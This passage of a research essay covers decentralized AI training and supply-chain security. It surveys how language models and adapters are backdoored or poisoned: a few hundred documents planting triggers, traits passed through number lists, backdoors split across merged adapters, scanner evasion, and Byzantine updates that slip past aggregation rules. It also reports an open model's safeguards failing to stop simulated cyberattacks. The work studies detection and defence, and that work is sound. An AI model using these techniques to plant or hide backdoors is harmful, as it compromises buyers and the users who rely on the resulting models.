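Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how far this kind of training could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2020. At that speed, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could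 become between 30 and 3,000 times larger, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up with the leading AI companies this decade.

The 2026 runs described so far fall well short of the earlier trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs before them used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵. Covenant-72B, the largest of the 2026 runs, used less than a twentieth of that. One year is limited evidence, though, and a single well-funded run could bring growth back to the earlier trend.

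Long is much more optimistic, because paid networks have grown far larger than volunteer ones. Bitcoin miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts, about one-seventieth as much. Long concludes that a network that paid its contributors could assemble far more computing power than any company.

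Long and Epoch AI both use Bitcoin as a guide but reach very different answers, because Long counts electricity and Epoch AI counts money. Money is the better measure because mining machines can't train language models, so somebody would have to buy AI processors, which cost far more per watt. On Epoch AI's figures, a training network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could afford about one gigawatt of AI equipment, enough to compete with a large company's data centre but not to far exceed it. Companies can also connect their own sites, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen of them.

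Networks could recruit the owners of existing chips instead of buying new ones. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 each. A network with 2 per cent of the world total would match one of those sites in computing power. To keep the chips for months, it would have to pay their owners at least as much as other customers do.

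Pluralis-8B had far more applicants than places. Even if all 612 internet addresses that applied had taken part at once, with similar hardware, the pool would have been equivalent to at most about 400 H100s.

### Starting from an open-weight model

Someone who starts with a downloaded model doesn't need this growth. The shipping company that wanted a contract assistant, or an anonymous seller of fine-tuned models, would have little reason to choose Covenant-72B as a base when they could download a much better model for free.

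The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier leading scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla put the gap at about four months, both on Epoch AI's index and by the length of task that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a gap of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models, dates and tests, but on all of them open models are far ahead of anything that strangers have trained from scratch.

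Fine-tuning such a model takes a small fraction of the work of building it. Covenant AI's own fine-tuning used about 1.3 per cent as many tokens as the main training. Networks can also share this later training. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines helped to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open model. Most only generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group used those attempts to adjust the model's weights. Slow connections therefore mattered less than they do in pre-training.

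Modest fine-tuning usually changes how a model uses its abilities more than it adds to them, so the base model sets a rough ceiling on how capable a model an anonymous seller can offer. That ceiling is now quite high. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese open-weight models, capable of much of the coding work that companies now buy from Anthropic.

Kimi K3 also did well on a test of AI research. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, models worked on their own for days to make a small language model train faster. Kimi K3 closed 52.2 per cent of the gap to the human record, almost as much as the closed model Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent. If open models become good enough to improve training methods, they could reduce the computation an open network needs.

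The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well open models can carry out cyberattacks. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Import AI (2026) reported a larger gap on a simulated operation that required linking many steps together. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than one of about the same age. By October the best open model was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. So it is too early to conclude that open models are steadily closing the gap.

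AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judged it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but failed the hardest levels of a test of writing attacks on software flaws. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A criminal would therefore not have needed an anonymous specialist to remove them. Users can in any case remove an open model's safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes.

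Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer, but Barnett notes that a model that takes tens of thousands of GPUs to train may need only a few to run. The most powerful component in an anonymous supply chain would thus come from a named company, while anonymous suppliers would provide the adapter and the hosting. For now, what companies such as Moonshot decide to release affects the danger far more than the growth of open training networks does. Kryś and colleagues suggested that such releases might stop, but Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights and the US government decided against a ban.

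### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to train the same model to completion on the same text twice, once in a data centre and once on an open network. Repeating it with different model sizes and numbers of participants would show how the losses grow. If a network of several thousand participants needed only about 1.6 times the hardware of a data centre, money would be the main obstacle to much larger models. If it needed six times as much or more, strangers would struggle to keep up even with generous funding.

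Epoch AI's forecast is easier to check, because organisers could publish the total computation for each run, including rejected work. A completed run above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2027 would suggest Epoch AI was too cautious. Another year without a run above 10²⁴ would count heavily against Long.

Testers could give the same dangerous-capability tests to an open-weight base model and to the best fine-tuned versions that anonymous suppliers have made from it. The tests would need to cover biology as well as cyberattacks, and testers would first need to train the base model not to refuse, so that they didn't mistake its refusals for a lack of ability. If the anonymous versions did no better than this retrained base model, regulators could concentrate on the original release. If they did much better, testing the base model before its release would underestimate the danger, and somebody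 would have to test the later versions too.

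## Whether poisoned data and fine-tuned parts can be detected

A tester can measure what a fine-tuned model can do by giving it hard tasks. These tests miss backdoors because the model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. The shipping company could have tried its contract assistant on thousands of contracts without seeing a wrong answer, as long as none named the port that triggered the faulty adapter.

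A buyer can look for tampering in a dataset by reading it, at least in principle, but a base model or an adapter is a file of numbers, which is harder to search.

### A few hundred documents

Data poisoning means adding examples to the training data to teach the model something its trainer did not intend. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

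The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make the attack less effective. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

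A backdoor that triggers something more complicated than gibberish might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't check whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally add after pre-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Covenant-72B was trained on about four times as much text as the largest of these models, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

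Poisoned data is harder for a buyer with many small sellers to detect if poisoning takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Suppose a buyer collects 100 million documents from 1,000 anonymous sellers, 100,000 from each. If poisoning took 0.1 per cent of the data, an attacker would need 100,000 bad documents. That is one seller's entire contribution, and a buyer who read a handful of them would probably notice. If poisoning takes 250 documents, only one in 400 of that seller's files would be bad. The attacker could also open 50 accounts and put five bad documents in each, so limiting how much each seller may supply would not help.

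### Searching a dataset

Suppose the buyer inspects a random 1 per cent of the documents. Each poisoned document has a 99 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so

chance of drawing at least one = 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

Recognising a poisoned document is the hard part. The sample contains a million documents, of which two or three are poisoned on average. If a filter catches half of all poisoned documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, the chance of flagging at least one poisoned document falls to about 71 per cent, and somebody has to pick it out from about 1,000 false alarms.

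Running the same filter over the whole dataset would remove about 125 of the 250 documents and produce 100,000 false alarms. It is unclear whether the remaining 125 would still plant the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250. But the buyer has an advantage against simple attacks, because a reader who recognises one poisoned document and works out the trigger phrase can search the whole dataset for it in minutes.

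Less obvious examples take away some of that advantage. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor without putting any harmful answers in the fine-tuning data. The poisoned examples paired dangerous questions with a one-word agreement. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights then gave harmful answers to new dangerous questions that contained the trigger, up to about 80 per cent of the time. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 10,000. A filter for harmful answers would find nothing, although a search for repetition might catch 50 dangerous questions with the same one-word reply. The attack also depends on the model, since GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to produce the one word and stop.

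### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found contamination that a careful reader could not recognise. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the fine-tuning.

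The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The team trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had it generate lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on what was left gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions. Copies trained on numbers from ordinary models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

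Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the other's, whatever the outputs are about. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. A buyer is therefore most exposed when it fine-tunes a popular open model on text written by an altered version of the same model. This could easily happen by accident, because sellers of machine-written text have good reason to use popular open models.

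Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it to a few tokens where models with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. But Draganov and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a version that spread between unrelated models and survived when another model paraphrased every example. Rewording bought data is cheap and may help, but a buyer can't depend on it.

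### Adapters that look harmless alone

Buyers sometimes combine several adapters, often by merging, which adds their weight changes together. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested a backdoored adapter that alters different parts of the network from those a useful adapter alters. After merging, the backdoor still worked, and accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by about one percentage point or less. Comparing accuracy before and after a merge therefore tells the buyer almost nothing. (One of the test models, a Llama with 3 billion weights, already complied with nearly all harmful requests before the merge, so its results say little about an attack meant to make it comply.)

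Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, split a backdoor between models. Before merging, each model responded to the trigger no more often than chance, but after merging the attack succeeded almost every time. Testing each component on arrival cannot find a backdoor like this. A buyer with 20 adapters can make 190 pairs, but it only has to test the combination it intends to run, and test again whenever it swaps an adapter.

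### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key and builds in a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision. Without the key, producing such an application is as hard as forging a digital signature. Someone who can only submit applications and see the decisions therefore has no practical way to find even one that the model treats differently from one without the backdoor.

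That result covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who examines the weights might still find the signature check. In a second result, the firm uses the correct training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. No efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one trained without tampering, even with all the weights and training data. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.) The proof covers only two simple designs, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

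*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. In its construction, backdoored and honest weights have almost the same statistical distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. The network must start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and its later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Ordinary language models aren't built like this. The result also covers only one kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

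A backdoor is harder to hide when it is planted through poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the examples, meaning the responses the model learns to give. If those examples teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the triggers too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose triggers are too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that escaped the defender.

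But the defender needs examples already marked as triggers, which a buyer with a suspicious dataset doesn't have. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024, or who craft training inputs to fit a secret key. So a buyer who trains on purchased data may face a long search, but cryptographic secrecy is a bigger concern for someone who buys finished weights, because the seller of an adapter can construct its weights however it likes.

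### Signatures and component lists

A buyer can check records of who made a component and from what, instead of searching it for tampering. A seller can sign a model's digital fingerprint, as a training participant could sign a data list, and the buyer's software can check the signature with the seller's public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for this in April 2025.

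Checking a file's signature detects practically any change made after signing, with almost no false alarms, but it doesn't detect backdoors that the seller put there before signing. The buyer also needs a genuine copy of the seller's public key, because otherwise an impostor's signature could pass the check.

A component list names the base model, datasets and adapters in a product, with their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI models and data. If somebody later discovers a poisoned dataset, companies that kept lists can tell which of their products contain it, provided the lists are accurate. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70 per cent and got it wrong in over half of cases. Those were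 mostly honest mistakes about a single fact, and a dishonest seller could give false information about much more than the licence.

Signatures are still useful when the seller is anonymous, because they let the seller build a track record under a pseudonym. Someone who has built a reputation by selling reliable adapters under one key for two years loses it if a buyer exposes a backdoor. Refusing components from new keys makes it harder to attack through 50 new accounts, but also shuts out honest newcomers.

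### Scanners

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started a programme in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works much less well on large, complex models. The other searches for an input that triggers the backdoor. This takes more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions. Models also learn shortcuts from their training data that act like triggers, so some false alarms point to real flaws that nobody planted.

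Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner feeds in the markers that normally open a conversation, which often makes the model repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. It then looks for recurring phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft tried it on 47 poisoned models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma.

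Another scanner checks a suspect model without running it, which appeals to a buyer who doesn't trust the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in its vocabulary. All fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and picks out the token with the most unusual change. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

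A customer of a hosting service may not have the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two methods that need only the ability to send prompts. One feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, and the other repeats the same prompt.

| Method | What the buyer needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
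| Microsoft, fixed response to the trigger (rates from AI News) | The model's files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Feeding answers back | Access to the model's answers | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |
| Repeating a prompt | Access to the model's answers | A trigger in 0.83% of attempts | 0 of 1,200 attempts on clean models |

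These false-alarm figures come from tests on very few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13, and a 26 per cent chance of flagging none of six. For the methods that only send prompts, the percentages are for a single attempt and rise with repeated attempts. At the average rates, 100 attempts with answers fed back would find a trigger in a backdoored model about 89 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean one about 16 per cent of the time. But results varied widely around these averages, and in one of the six models neither method found anything.

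Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 100 adapters on a market has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 88 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of clean adapters. Out of 1,000 adapters, it would flag about nine backdoored ones and 50 clean ones. A buyer with plenty of alternatives can discard all 59, but a marketplace that banned sellers based on the same scan would mostly ban honest ones.

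The bigger weakness of these tests is the kind of backdoor they used. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code, where the response varies. The contract assistant's backdoor also produces varied responses, and its trigger is an ordinary place name. The largest model the scanner was tested on had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3, one of the best open models to build an adapter on, is 200 times larger. Khilar's main tests used models of about 360 million weights. Khilar also cites a study of detectors built specifically for adapters. With base models of 1.5 billion weights, these detectors always rated a poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a clean one. With base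 models of 7 billion, they did so only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a method better suited to varied responses. They trained a second, presumably clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it fails to match the suspect on prompts at or near it. They then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by the size of the mismatch. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ten highest groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for eight backdoored models, while a random order would score about 0.02. The team deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A shipping company could include such prompts by using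 its own contracts, which name real ports, so the method is more promising for specialist buyers than for general ones.

Attackers can also read about these detection methods and try to evade them. Khilar trained backdoored models to score low on the scanner's measurement, and the scanner then missed the trigger every time, while the attack worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack against their own method and found that hiding the backdoor also weakened it. This result is encouraging, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence.

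### Removal without detection

A buyer who can't tell whether an adapter is poisoned could try to remove any attack by training it further on clean data, but this often fails. Khilar found that after one pass through clean data, the attack still succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same aim as the suspected one, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse when it sees the known trigger. Backdoors with the same aim change the model's activations in similar ways, so removing one weakens the other. Across three families of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the hidden backdoor's success rate fell from between 55 and 93 per cent to between 0 and 7 per cent. On the Llama model, ordinary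 fine-tuning on safe answers left the rate between 24 and 88 per cent.

The defender needs the weights, a few hundred examples and a correct guess about what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor with a different aim did not reliably remove the hidden one. The shipping company would have to anticipate false statements about delay costs to protect itself against them. Cleaning raises no false alarms, since the buyer can treat every adapter alike, but it may reduce quality somewhat. The Mistral models' helpfulness scores fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Even at a 7 per cent success rate, an attacker who knows the trigger and can make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

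Buyers who do their own training on purchased data can also use the defence described in *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They add a harmless trigger to 20 to 30 per cent of the examples and give those examples a new set of labels. Once the model is in use, they add the same trigger to every input and accept only the new labels, which the attacker's examples never used. In tests on classifying reviews as positive or negative, attack success fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 0.3 and 14 per cent, and accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. The method doesn't help someone who bought a finished adapter, because the buyer must control the training.

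*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it if the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. For example, suppose the correct answer for x always equals the answer for x + r minus the answer for r. The user can pick r at random, ask the model those two questions instead and subtract the answers, so an attacker who controls x no longer controls the model's inputs. Questions about shipping contracts have no such pattern. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem for models in general, and advise organisations to combine testing with checks on where a model came from.

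### A sealed test for buyers

The TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors on models withheld from the detectors' developers. An independent laboratory could do the same for components from anonymous sellers. It would commission adapters for a current open-weight model, some clean and some with backdoors planted by people who had read the scanners' code. The test would need to include backdoors that are triggered by ordinary words, that produce varied responses, or that are split between two adapters. Each screening team would receive only what a buyer gets: the adapter, its signature, the seller's component list and the base model.

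The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a scanner flags fewer than 1 per cent of clean adapters, the laboratory would need to run it on about 300 clean adapters with no false alarms. For datasets, the laboratory could hide 250 poisoned documents among 100 million and give each team a fixed budget for cleaning. It would then train a model on each team's cleaned data and check whether the backdoor still worked, which matters more to a buyer than how many poisoned documents the team found.

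A buyer could reasonably rely on screening adapters for everyday uses if the teams caught at least 90 per cent of the backdoored ones, kept false alarms below 1 per cent, and spent less on screening than a buyer saves by buying anonymously. If attackers who knew the scanners got most of their backdoors past them, the shipping company would do better to train its own adapter or buy one from a seller it can name. The results would also help a court decide whether a manufacturer could have discovered the fault in a component it bought.

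## Whether a training run can withstand malicious participants

A buyer can spend days testing a finished adapter before using it, but the organisers of an open training run have only minutes to judge each update because the next round builds on it. A malicious participant could try to ruin the model, which the organisers would soon notice, or to plant a backdoor, which they might miss.

### Why a plain average fails

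Computer scientists use "Byzantine" for a participant who may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one such participant can set a plain average to any value.

Take a single weight and five participants. Four honest ones send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth wants the average to be −10 and so sends −54.2:

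(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 − 54.2) ÷ 5 = −10

The attacker needs to know the other numbers to hit −10 exactly, but a rough guess does nearly as much damage.

Using the median, the middle number when all five are in order, gives 1.0 and defeats the attack. Limiting the size of each number also helps. Ignoring sign, the median size here is 1.1. If the software shrinks anything larger to that size, the attacker's −54.2 becomes −1.1 and the average is 0.6. The weight still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

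Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that compares whole updates instead of single numbers. It measures how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the closest neighbours. Their proof requires the number of participants to be more than two plus twice the number of attackers, so a round with 20 updates could contain up to eight malicious ones.

Rules of this kind can discard useful updates even when every participant is honest. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model on images of handwritten digits, half of which showed one digit and a quarter another. With Krum or either of two kinds of median, the model learned only the two common digits, because the rules treated updates about the other eight as outliers. Language data is also uneven, so a median could suppress what a few participants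 learn from text in a rare language.

### Small changes over many rounds

In the example, a patient attacker would send 0.9 instead of −54.2. The median would still be 1.0, compared with a midpoint of 1.05 for the four honest numbers, so the attacker gains just as much. And 0.9 looks normal because an honest participant sent it too. The shift is only 0.05 per round, but honest errors tend to cancel out over time, while the attacker's shifts accumulate and could total 50 after 1,000 rounds.

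*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can defeat the median-type rules and Krum by keeping every change within the normal variation between participants, which they can estimate from their own machines' data. When 20 per cent of the participants were malicious, they could halve a small image classifier's accuracy. They could also plant a backdoor without reducing its accuracy.

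Karimireddy and colleagues then proved that any rule that uses only the current round's updates has this weakness. Their remedy is to keep a running average, called momentum, of each participant's updates. Suppose honest updates vary by about 0.1 from round to round. Averaging over 100 rounds shrinks that variation to about 0.01, so a participant who always sends 0.15 too little stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a limit on how far any update may lie from the previous round's result. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later described an attack that evades the limit by using the previous round's result, which the system sends to every participant.

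The remedy also assumes that the malicious participants stay the same throughout the run. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee that training reaches the right answer if a different group can misbehave in each round. On an open network, one person can create that situation by leaving and rejoining under a new name.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the scoring software used for Covenant-72B, judges an update by its effect on the model and not by its distance from other updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it in an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion weights. The validator picks a small random sample of training text and calculates

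score = loss before the update − loss after a small step along the update

For example, if the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the update scores 0.002. An update that damages the model raises the loss, so it gets a negative score.

These scores vary so much from round to round that one round is weak evidence about a participant, and in the earlier run the validator could test only five participants per round. It therefore ranked those five against one another and adjusted a long-term rating for each, much as chess organisations rate players who don't all play one another.

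A second test is meant to catch participants who copy someone else's update. The validator measures how much each update improves the model on the participant's assigned text and on text chosen at random. An honest update should help more with the assigned text. In Covenant-72B, a participant whose update helped more with the random text received a negative score. The validator also ran quick checks for updates that were late, badly formatted or based on an outdated copy of the model. In the earlier run, each failure cut one part of the participant's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduced that part to 24 per cent of its original value.

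Finally, the software scaled the chosen updates relative to their median size before averaging them, which stops the −54.2 attack. Gauntlet should therefore cope well with lazy participants and crude saboteurs. It also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the validator. In the earlier run, the validator with the largest stake (tokens it had deposited and could lose for cheating) supplied the list of participants whose updates everyone else would use.

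### Whether a backdoor would pass

No one seems to have published an attempt to get a backdoor past Gauntlet. The 2025 simulations covered one participant who trained on twice as much text as the others and one who fell three rounds behind. Lidin and colleagues concede that malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect remains a risk. Gauntlet's design suggests that it usually wouldn't detect a backdoor, but this is an inference.

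Gauntlet measures loss on ordinary text, which is very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger. A participant could do all the assigned work honestly and mix in a few poisoned documents. At the settings Lidin and colleagues give for Covenant-72B, each participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be less than 4 per cent of one round's tokens, or less than one token in 2,500 if spread over 100 rounds. The participant's update would still lower the loss, and would still lower it most on the assigned text.

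Some features of the run would make the attack harder. The compression left out most of each update, so a faint signal might take many rounds to reach the model. Other participants' clean updates would keep diluting it, and Covenant's later fine-tuning might weaken it further. Nobody has measured how much these features help. However, the coordinator can't search for the poisoned documents, as a buyer of data could, because they never leave the participant's machine.

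### One malicious stage in a pipeline

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor, even though it may never see the text going in or the answers coming out. They divided a Llama model with one billion weights into four stages, gave the attacker the second, and fine-tuned the model on financial conversations.

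The model responded safely to about 80 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger, but to 6 per cent with it. The loss on held-out financial text was almost the same as in a run without an attacker, so somebody watching the usual training curves would have seen nothing wrong. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of harmful requests, although a cruder version of the attack didn't survive.

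The result doesn't transfer directly to a run like Pluralis-8B. The attacker had to know the original model in advance, which is easy when participants are fine-tuning a public model but impossible when they are training a new one from random weights. In the experiment, each stage also ran on only one machine. Pluralis ran several copies of each stage and partly averaged them, which would probably dilute a tampered copy. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and did not test any defences.

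Pluralis has developed a defence for pipelines, *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), that targets sabotage but not backdoors. It places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that normally pass through, and compares every new message with that average in four ways. A message that deviates too far counts as a violation, and a participant is banned at the fifth violation, or immediately if the deviation is extreme.

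One set of tests used 128 workers and a model of 600 million weights, with a quarter of the workers at each stage malicious. When attackers sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss was 11.76 without the defence and 3.81 with it, compared with 3.82 in a clean run. The verifiers completely missed some attacks, including ones that reversed the sign of some gradients, but those attacks raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99. In the largest test, with four billion weights and 176 workers, the verifiers caught 69 per cent of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 above that of a clean run.

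Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that attackers who stay below the detection threshold can push the model only a limited distance from where training would otherwise have taken it. This is reassuring about sabotage but offers little assurance about backdoors, which can be severe while hardly changing the model's ordinary performance, and they list backdoors among the remaining threats. The method needs verifiers that everyone trusts, honest machines at the first and last stages, and a period at the start with no attackers. Pluralis-8B could have met all these conditions, since the company ran both end stages and the start of training itself, and its central trainers could have acted as verifiers. Pluralis-13B no longer routed activations through central trainers, which removed the obvious place to put verifiers.

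### Neighbours who vote

The best published results against backdoors during shared training come from CHORUS. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed it for organisations, such as hospitals, that want to fine-tune a model together but can't pool their data. There is no validator. Each participant trains an adapter, sends it to its neighbours, and averages the adapters it receives with its own.

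In the main experiments, 16 participants had three neighbours each, and one participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. This backdoor spread to participants who had never seen a poisoned example. By the last few rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63 per cent of triggered requests on average, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the refusal rate stayed close to normal for about the first ten rounds and then rose steeply, so an early check would have missed the backdoor.

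CHORUS cut the neighbours' average to at most 2.2 per cent with two tests that receivers run on an adapter before merging it. In the first, a receiver writes a prompt that includes an example of the model refusing a request containing an arbitrary word, then asks a new question containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor copies the example far more readily than a clean adapter does. The receiver repeats this 30 times and flags the adapter if it refuses more than a quarter of the time. All the receivers then share their scores and decide by majority vote.

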